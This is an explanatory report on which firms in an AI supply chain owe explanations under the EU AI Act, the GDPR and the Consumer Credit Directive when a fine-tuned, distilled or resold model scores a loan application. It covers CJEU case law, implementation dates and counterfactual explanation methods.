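# Who must explain an AI model after it is fine-tuned, distilled or resold

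## Modified and resold models, and the duties to explain them

A derivative model is an AI model that a firm makes from an existing one by training it further, distilling it into another model or compressing it. Many commercial AI products run on derivative models because adapting a capable model costs far less than training one from scratch. The firm that sells the product may have had no part in training the original model, and the organisation that buys it may not know which model that was. Any law that requires someone to explain an AI model or its decisions has to specify which firm in the supply chain owes the explanation, and to whom.

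The main such law in the European Union is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It places different duties on firms that supply models, firms that supply products built on those models, and organisations that use the products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older law on personal data, also gives people rights over some automated decisions.

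### A chain of four firms

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model has 8 billion of them. A software firm fine-tunes it to assess loan applications, then distils the result into a model with 1 billion parameters, which costs much less to run. A reseller sells the smaller model under its own name. A lender buys it and uses it to score a consumer's loan application. The lender refuses the loan based on the score, and the applicant asks why.

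The lender has never seen the training data and may never have heard of the developer. The developer does not know that anyone uses its model to assess loans. The software firm knows what it did to the model but has no dealings with the applicant, and perhaps none with the lender.

The duties depend on what the product does as much as on who made it. The AI Act imposes strict requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, and its Annex III lists many of the uses that put a system in that class. *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission, lists credit scoring for consumer loans and mortgages as high-risk, even where a credit agency computes the score and another company makes the decision. The loan product is therefore high-risk, though a chatbot that only helps applicants fill in the form would not be.

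### What each change does to the model

A language model has an architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, and a set of parameters. Most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, usually specialised, set of data. The software firm feeds in past loan applications with known outcomes, measures the error in the model's predictions, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The architecture and the number of parameters normally stay the same. Some firms freeze the original weights and train a small addition instead. In low-rank adaptation, a common method of this kind, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns becomes W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16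 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The firm trains only B and A, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The share of new numbers is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes, because a model that once continued any kind of text now returns loan assessments.

In distillation, a firm trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. The software firm runs many applications through it and records the probabilities it gives, say 0.7 for refusal and 0.3 for approval. It then trains the student to match them. A common measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outputs, where p is the teacher's probability for an output and q is the student's. The sum is zero when the teacher's and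 student's probabilities agree exactly.

Distillation trains a separate network, the student, to imitate an existing one, the teacher, which stays unchanged. The student has its own weights and often its own architecture. Unless the firm built it by cutting down the teacher, none of its weights come from the teacher. It only approximates the teacher's behaviour, most reliably on inputs like those the firm used in training. The two networks can agree on nearly every application and still compute their answers in different ways, so an accurate explanation of the teacher may be wrong about the student.

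Compression makes a model smaller without aiming to teach it anything new. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so 8 billion weights that fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each fill 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The architecture and number of weights stay the same, but nearly every weight is rounded. Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little. A compressed model's outputs usually stay close to the original's, though the decision can still change for an applicant near the cut-off. Engineers often count distillation as compression too, but it differs from quantisation and pruning because it produces new weights instead of working on the original ones.

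Resale means supplying another firm's model or system, with or without changes, often under the seller's own name. Even when the weights stay the same, resale changes the contract behind the product and sometimes the documents the buyer receives.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

The lender buys a whole system, of which the model is one part. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. In the loan product, the model is the 1-billion-parameter network. The rest of the system includes the form that collects the applicant's details, the template that turns them into text, the cut-off score for refusal and the screen that the loan officer reads. The reseller can therefore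 change who gets a loan by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

Lawmakers have drawn this boundary less clearly. Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Article 3 of the AI Act likewise defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" on its own. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many different products.

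In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn out the model's behaviour.

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and most of them fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A firm that puts a system into service under its own name, for its own use, is also a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

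The lender is a deployer. The developer is a provider if its model counts as general-purpose, which it almost certainly does. In its published answers on such models, the European Commission says that, as a rough indicator, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment of training text. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore pass the threshold after about 2 trillion words or fragments, and recent models of this size have been trained on well over that.

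The two firms in the middle are harder to classify. A reseller that left the software firm's name on the product would ordinarily be a distributor, a lesser role, but selling under its own name can make it a provider. The Act has separate tests for firms that change a general-purpose model and for firms that change or rebrand a high-risk system.

### Four duties to explain

An explanation duty, in the broad sense, is any legal duty to make a model, a system or a decision understandable to somebody. The AI Act contains four kinds that bear on derivative models:

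- Documentation: the provider of a general-purpose model owes it to regulators and to firms that build on the model.
- Instructions for use: the provider of a high-risk system owes them to the deployer.
- Notice that AI is in use or made the content: the provider or the deployer, depending on the case, owes it to the people concerned.
- Explanation of a decision: the deployer owes it to the person affected.

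*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to keep a technical file on the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and to produce it when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) or a national authority asks. The provider must also supply a second set of documents, without being asked, to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. These documents must give the firms a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

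An exemption in the same article could leave the loan chain without either set of documents. A provider doesn't have to supply them if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Downloadable weights alone are therefore not enough, and the European Commission adds that the provider must not monetise the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, far more than this one used. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Apart from those, the software firm may start work with only the material that the developer had to publish to qualify, and the weights in that material explain very little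 about the model.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that may lower that accuracy, and any later changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system. They must also describe the system's capacity to supply information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider that sells the lender a scoring product with no explanation feature could argue that this item does not apply. It would have more trouble avoiding the general requirement that the lender be able to interpret the scores, because that requirement has no such qualifier.

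Both providers and deployers have notice duties. Under *Article 50* in the European Commission's edition, providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, certain published texts on matters of public interest, and their use of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Almost none of these duties apply to the loan product. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems that work only in the background need no interaction notice and short sequences of numbers need no marking, so a bare credit score requires neither. A chatbot that discussed the loan with the applicant would not be exempt in the same way.

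The lender must still give notice, under a different article. *Article 26* in the European Commission's edition requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the deployer should also tell them the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and that they have a right to an explanation.

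*Article 86* in the European Commission's edition sets out that right. Subject to several conditions, a person whom such a decision seriously affects can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. So the lender must answer the applicant, even though it knows the least about the model. This makes some sense because the lender knows its own procedure, including whether an officer reviewed the score and what else counted. But to explain the reasons behind the score, it depends on information from the firms above it in the supply chain.

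### When the duties apply

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the starting date for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Many guides give the original date, 2 August 2026. One reason for the change was the lack of technical standards that firms could use to show they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

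| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines; notice duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
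| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I |

The Act also exempts high-risk systems from its high-risk rules if they reach the market before their date in the table, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, even if unchanged. If one unit was lawfully sold before the relevant date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A reseller that launched the loan product in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, but it could lose the exemption if the software firm distilled a new version in 2028.

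The European Union did not postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant refused a loan today can cite Article 86, but the lender can reply that no system yet counts as high-risk under it. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR is probably the safer basis for a claim.

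## What a person can demand when AI output informed a decision

The refused applicant can turn to three EU laws, all of which can require the lender to answer. The GDPR covers decisions that software makes from personal data. The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers most consumer loans other than mortgages. Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems in many fields besides credit, but it is doubtful whether anyone can enforce it before December 2027.

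### The GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, which here is the lender. Article 13 requires the controller to inform people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 when it obtains data about them elsewhere, for instance from a credit agency. Article 15 lets people ask for information themselves. Under all three articles, a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 regulates must disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the person.

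Notices under Articles 13 and 14 usually reach the applicant before the lender decides, so they can only describe the method in general terms. After a refusal, the applicant can ask about that specific decision under Article 15. The lender has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, and normally cannot charge for it.

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner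 (2025) consider that credit checks probably fall under the exception for decisions authorised by law. The lender must still let the applicant get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Lenders used to be able to avoid Article 22 by relying on the word "solely". Human review never counted if the reviewer merely passed on the software's verdict, because the reviewer needed the training and authority to depart from it. But according to Wendehorst and Dorffner, many lawyers thought Article 22 did not apply once a person checked each case, even if that person habitually trusted the software. Scholars also disputed whether the GDPR gave a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since changed the position on both points.

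### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

A consumer, whom the court papers call OQ, was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked the agency about the logic behind the score and demanded that it erase some data, according to the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

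In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, provided that the firm receiving the score draws "strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank had taken a decision, the agency could refuse to explain the logic behind the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

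*On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, interprets the ruling to mean that a fully automated step counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in the final one. On that reading, Article 22 still applies to the lender if its loan officers nearly always follow the score. The CJEU did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The law firm Michalsons notes that the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

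The ruling helps the loan applicant less than it helped OQ. SCHUFA held data about OQ and computed the score itself. If the lender runs the 1-billion-parameter model on its own computers, the reseller and the software firm never handle the applicant's data, so the applicant has no right of access against them. If the reseller hosts the model and scores applicants only on the lender's instructions, it is normally a processor under the GDPR, and the lender must still answer the applicant's access request. The reseller would be in SCHUFA's position only if it scored people as its own business. The gap that worried the CJEU therefore remains when a firm sells a scoring model as a product.

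### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, CK's credit score was actually good. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found the agency had infringed the GDPR by failing to provide meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. CK tried to have that finding enforced, but the Vienna city authority refused, and the resulting dispute reached the CJEU.

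In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that a person can demand an explanation of the individual decision. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach the result, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which would tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

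The word "actually" matters for derivative models. The distilled student scored the applicant, so an account of how its teacher weighs income and debt would describe a procedure that nobody used on this application.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that a national rule cannot decide in advance whether secrecy outweighs access, so datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* treats section 4(6) as contrary to EU law. A controller that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The company can keep its algorithm secret but "must explain it", according to the title of cdbf.ch's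 *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

The lender therefore cannot refuse the applicant's request just because the software firm considers its model confidential. But the procedure depends on the controller having the confidential information and being able to hand it over. A lender that bought a product whose workings it cannot inspect may have only the product and its manual to give the court.

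### The Consumer Credit Directive

For an ordinary consumer loan, the most useful right is probably the newest one, in Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The decision need not be solely automated, so a loan officer's involvement does not exempt the lender. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the refusal. The lender must tell them of the refusal without delay and, where relevant, that it used automated processing.

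The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. A directive works through national law, so the applicant has to rely on their own country's version. Wendehorst and Dorffner describe how Austria was rewriting its consumer credit act to do this.

The same article limits what the lender may consider, and the applicant can check the explanation against those limits. The assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, spending and other financial circumstances. It must not use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, or information from social networks. A lender whose scoring model derives from a language model could break this rule unintentionally. If an applicant mentions an illness in a free-text box and the system passes that text to the model, the illness may affect the score. The lender cannot rule this out unless it knows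 what text the model receives.

Mortgages fall under a separate directive without these explanation rules, so a refused mortgage applicant depends more on the GDPR and, eventually, on Article 86.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One amendment would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Another would give controllers more room to refuse access requests they consider abusive. The bill that became law in July 2026 was separate and did not change the GDPR. The applicant can rely on the current Article 22 unless the EU adopts the amendments.

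### Article 86, phrase by phrase

The European Parliament added Article 86 in June 2023. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position had contained anything like it. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the Act's only individual right in the strict sense.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act is against the deployer and covers a decision "taken by the deployer". This wording fits a lender that runs the AI system and makes the decision itself. It fits less well when a credit agency runs the system and a bank decides, because the agency is then the deployer but did not take the decision, while the bank took the decision but may not be a deployer. The SCHUFA judgment closes that gap under the GDPR, but nothing in the text of Article 86 does.

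The deployer must have decided "on the basis of the output" of the system. This wording omits the GDPR's "solely", so a human can take part in the decision. How much the output must have mattered is less certain. A recital refers to decisions based mainly on the output, but Wendehorst and Dorffner argue for a wider test that would cover any use that by its nature could substantially influence the result. They reason that lawmakers cannot have meant to enact a right that adds nothing to Article 22 of the GDPR, which SCHUFA had already widened. The argument is sensible, but a court would have to go beyond the recital to accept it.

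Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than the safety components of critical infrastructure in point 2. The Annex leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, so an applicant refused a loan because of a fraud alert could not use Article 86. A provider can also take some Annex III systems out of the high-risk class, for instance if they only perform a narrow procedural task. AlgoSoc warns that firms may overuse these exceptions. Wendehorst and Dorffner would respect an exemption that the provider validly claimed, but would not let a deployer avoid the duty to explain by arguing that it used a high-risk system in a harmless way. Credit scoring should not raise this problem, because the Act never allows the exemption for a system that profiles people.

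The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person's own view counts, so the lender could not object that the refusal did no real harm to the applicant's rights.

A "clear and meaningful" explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The lender can describe the system's role from its own records. The main elements will normally include the reasons for the score if the score largely determined the decision. The article sets no deadline or form for the explanation. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for the same Austrian ministry, points out that the article does not specify what information companies must provide. There was no case law when the report was written in February 2025, though a first request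 for a ruling had reached the CJEU in Yettel Bulgaria (C-806/24).

The right in Article 86 applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc concludes that the GDPR takes precedence wherever it gives a right to an explanation. The credit directive now gives one for consumer loans too, so Article 86 adds little there. Article 86 should matter more when an employer uses an AI ranking to shortlist candidates but makes a real choice among them, since that decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and no credit law applies. AlgoSoc says it also matters for decisions that do not rely on personal data, because the GDPR does not cover them.

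### Whether Article 86 works yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

An applicant who wants to use Article 86 now can argue that lawmakers left it out of the postponement when they rewrote the list of starting dates. The recital on the delay cites missing technical standards and national authorities, but a lender can explain why it refused a loan without either. Annex III already lists credit scoring, so the loan product is clearly the kind of system Article 86 covers.

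The lender answers that a system does not become high-risk just by appearing in Annex III. Article 6, which is in Section 1, gives the list that effect. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the classification rules are among those postponed.

The transitional rule for systems already on the market, in Article 111(2), gives the lender a further and probably better argument. It frees the operators of such systems, including deployers, from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III. Any system that a lender uses today is on the market before December 2027, so the rule would exclude Article 86 even if the system already counted as high-risk, and would continue to do so after that date for as long as the design stayed the same. An applicant could reply that the recital on this rule concerns giving providers time and sparing them new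 certification, not removing a right from individuals. That is a fair point about the rule's purpose, but the wording favours the lender.

No official statement settles when Article 86 starts to apply. The recitals on the new dates do not mention it, and the European Commission's online edition shows the article unamended, with no comment on its timing. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date, but it predates the amendment. The *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the Bavarian business association vbw, advises that high-risk duties bind both providers and deployers from the new dates, and that the transitional rule protects both.

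The EU postponed Article 26, which contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped decide about them, so someone who tried to use Article 86 today might not know that AI had played any part. To fill this gap, Wendehorst and Dorffner propose that a deployer should have to give some account of how it reached its decision where there are objective signs of AI use, such as how common it is in the sector. No court has yet adopted this proposal.

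### What consumer groups want

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the main European federation of consumer organisations, asks for EU guidelines on Article 86 of the AI Act. BEUC wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. It also wants people who get an unsatisfactory answer to be able to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If guidelines do not work, BEUC wants lawmakers to consider changing the law.

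BEUC also argues that Dun & Bradstreet should govern Article 86, because both use the word "meaningful" and both rights exist so that people can exercise other rights. This is persuasive on how clear the explanation should be. BEUC also says that the explanation should help people detect breaches of the AI Act, such as poor training data or inadequate validation. The text of Article 86 offers less support for that, because it covers the elements of a decision. Training and validation are the provider's work, and a lender often knows little about them.

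The July 2026 amendment granted only part of what BEUC asked for. It added deployers' duties under Article 26 to the topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but did not add Article 86. In Austria, the project behind *Enlightenment 4.0* has produced separate guidance manuals for companies and consumers. Businesses have mostly responded to the timetable rather than to BEUC's list. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks were pleased to have more time.

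### A draft explanation for the applicant

The table drafts the lender's letter, with invented figures, and shows where it would need help.

| Sentence in the letter | Can the lender write it alone? |
|---|---|
| "On 1 December 2026 we refused your application for a loan of €6,000." | Yes |
| "Software gave you 54 points out of 100 for likelihood of repayment, and we normally refuse anyone below 60." | Yes, if it set the cut-off itself; otherwise it must ask the reseller |
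| "A loan officer saw the score and could have overruled it, which our officers do in about 3 cases in 100." | Yes, from its own records |
| "The software used your income, rent, existing debts and time in your current job." | Only in part: it knows what the form collected, but the reseller must confirm what reached the model |
| "Your credit card debt and your short time in the job lowered the score most." | No: it needs an explanation method that works on the model that produced the score |
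| "With €2,000 less card debt and no other change, you would have scored 61 and we would have approved the loan." | Yes, if it can run the application again on the same version of the model |
| "In tests on people with similar incomes, the software wrongly predicted default in 8 cases out of 100." | No: the software firm holds the test results |
| "You can ask a member of staff to look again, give us your side and contest the refusal." | Yes |

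Leaving out the test result is easier to defend than leaving out any other sentence, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not clearly require it. The result would still help someone who wanted to challenge the software in general, as BEUC hopes people will.

The lender should try hardest to include the sentence about €2,000 less debt. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation, and the lender can produce it without knowing the model's weights or training data, by changing one figure on the form and reading the new score. This requires a product that allows such reruns and a supplier that keeps old versions available. If the reseller has replaced the model since the refusal, the new score comes from a different model than the one used to assess the application.

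A lender that cannot rerun the model or get reasons from its suppliers can still tell the applicant the score, the cut-off and its own procedure. This is not enough under Dun & Bradstreet, because the applicant would learn that the software decided the matter but not what in their finances counted against them.

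## What the right-to-explanation debate found

Between 2016 and 2018, legal scholars debated whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and whether such a right would help them. The CJEU has since answered most of the first question. Scholars still disagree about how useful explanations are, and this disagreement affects what a lender should ask of its suppliers.

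### Whether the right existed

The dispute began with a short paper for computer scientists, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), in which Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. They relied on the duty in Articles 13 and 14 to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and on the safeguards in Article 22. They thought an explanation should at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that a reader could tell which features count most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority.

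Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contained no such right. They distinguished explanations of how a system works from explanations of one decision. A credit agency can say in general which types of data it uses, or it can say how much each factor weighed in one person's score. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Beforehand, a firm can normally explain only the system, because there is no decision to give reasons for yet.

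Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists safeguards such as human intervention, but not a right to have an individual decision explained after it is made. Only Recital 71 mentions that right, and a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot create one. The omission seems deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed putting the right in the binding text, but the final law followed the Council's suggestion to put it in a recital instead.

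Articles 13 and 14 did not give people a right to have a decision explained either, because the notices they require come before the decision. Article 15 was harder to rule out because a person can use it after the decision. Wachter and colleagues argued that it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so it must cover the same general information. They called the remaining right a "right to be informed".

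In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions is a right to explanation, even though the provision doesn't use that phrase. They considered information meaningful if it enables a person without technical training to do something, such as contest the decision or work out whether they have a discrimination claim. They found the drafting history inconclusive because negotiators rejected many proposals for many reasons.

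They also attacked both distinctions. Most trained models are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Anyone who fully understood such a model and had the applicant's data could work out the result before the lender announced it. On this view, a complete explanation of the system already explains every decision.

That is true of complete explanations, but nobody can give an applicant a complete and usable explanation of a network with 1 billion parameters. A usable summary might be that, on average, debt affects scores more than income does, which could be correct without explaining why this applicant was refused. Selbst and Powles would answer that the summary is then not meaningful to this applicant. I therefore think their reading of "meaningful" is the stronger part of their case, and that determinism adds little to it.

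Products built on language models are also less likely to be deterministic, because these models often choose each word at random according to its probability. If the loan product worked that way, the same application could score 54 on one run and 58 on the next. The software firm can avoid this by calculating the score directly from the model's probabilities.

Malgieri and Comandé also defended a right in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017). They argued that people need "legibility", meaning both access to information and the ability to understand it, and that this should cover a model's design and how a firm uses it. They warned that even the controller may be unable to understand a machine-learning model. The lender is in this position because it bought a model that three other firms had handled.

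### What the court settled

In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the CJEU sided with defenders of the right to explanation and held that the right covers individual decisions. Its reasoning is close to the functional test that Selbst and Powles proposed. According to *Europe's highest court compels disclosure of automated decision making procedures*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court linked the information a person receives to their ability to give their view and challenge the decision.

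Commentators describe the ruling differently. *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, by the law firm Stibbe, treats the right as confirmed, while Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, says the court "arguably confirmed" it. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a journal article published about four months after the ruling, still calls the right contested and describes Articles 13 to 15 as mainly rights to information. That position is hard to defend for decisions under Article 22.

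The GDPR may not give people a right to an explanation when a decision is only partly automated. Edwards and Veale (2017) argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* that Article 15 might cover such decisions, because it requires information "at least" in Article 22 cases. AlgoSoc reads the SCHUFA ruling as making the right depend on Article 22's conditions. If that is correct, a loan applicant whose case was truly weighed by a loan officer would have to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive or Article 86 of the AI Act for an explanation.

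The argument about timing now holds only for the advance notices under Articles 13 and 14. The court left trade secrets to be weighed case by case. It did not decide how much detail an explanation needs, or whether a counterfactual explanation is always enough.

### Kinds of explanation

Edwards and Veale sorted explanations by what a firm can produce. Model-centric explanations give everyone the same information about the model. Subject-centric explanations describe how the model behaves on inputs similar to a particular case, such as one loan application. The table applies these categories to the loan product, using invented answers.

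| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might learn | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric: set-up and training | "The model learned from a larger one trained on past loans." | Software firm |
| Model-centric: performance | "It wrongly predicts default in 8 cases out of 100." | Software firm, or the lender for its own customers |
| Model-centric: overall logic | "Across all applicants, existing debt affects the score most." | Any firm that can run many applications |
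| Subject-centric: sensitivity | "With €2,000 less card debt, you would have passed." | Any firm that can rerun the application |
| Subject-centric: similar cases | "Most past borrowers like you missed payments." | Software firm, if it kept the training data |
| Subject-centric: similar treatment | "Most people with your score were new in their jobs." | Lender, from its own records |
| Subject-centric: reliability | "The score is less reliable for self-employed people like you." | Software firm |

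Distillation makes explanations that cite similar cases less trustworthy. The student model learned from the teacher model's probabilities, so the most similar record in its training data may show what the teacher predicted about a borrower rather than whether the borrower repaid.

Explaining how a model treats applications similar to a given one is usually easier than explaining the whole model, because fewer combinations of inputs matter. But Edwards and Veale suspected that such explanations might not help the people who most want them. People who find a decision strange are more likely than average to be unusual cases, and a simplified account of a model captures typical cases but misses unusual ones. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that they had no data on how often this happens.

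They also described explanations that need no access to a model's internals. A firm can record how the model answers many inputs, train a simpler model to imitate those answers, and explain the simpler one. A reseller could do this without the software firm's secrets, though it would be explaining an imitation of a distilled model, which itself imitates another model.

### How counterfactual explanations work

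*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. None of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result.

Finding one is an optimisation problem. If x is the actual application, f(x′) is the model's score for an altered application x′, and y′ is the score needed, the method looks for the x′ that minimises

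λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises moving far from the real application. The weight λ rises until the score is close enough to the target. The method measures distance by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results.

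Suppose the median absolute deviation is €1,000 for card debt and 24 months for time in a job. Cutting the debt by €2,000 gives a distance of 2. If 18 more months in the job would also lift the score past 60, the distance is only 0.75, so the formula ranks that change as nearer. The applicant may well find it easier to repay €2,000 than to wait 18 months. The "nearest" change therefore depends on how the firm measures distance, which somebody has to choose.

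The paper recommends giving several counterfactuals, which helps with choice but leaves other problems. An applicant who uses savings to pay off the debt changes two inputs, and the lower savings might cancel the gain. A counterfactual also applies to only one version of the model, so it does not guarantee the result of a later application. Even so, counterfactuals suit a supply chain better than most methods, because the lender only has to rerun the application with changed inputs.

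### Whether explanations help

Edwards and Veale doubted that individual explanations were the right remedy. Data protection law gives rights to individuals, but algorithms often harm people by how they classify groups. Bias may be visible only across all applicants.

Goodman and Flaxman simulated lending to white and non-white applicants who all had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the model's 95% confidence interval was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, the lender refused non-white applicants when they made up less than 30% of the population. The model had too little data about them to make a sufficiently certain estimate, so nothing in a refused applicant's finances would explain the decision.

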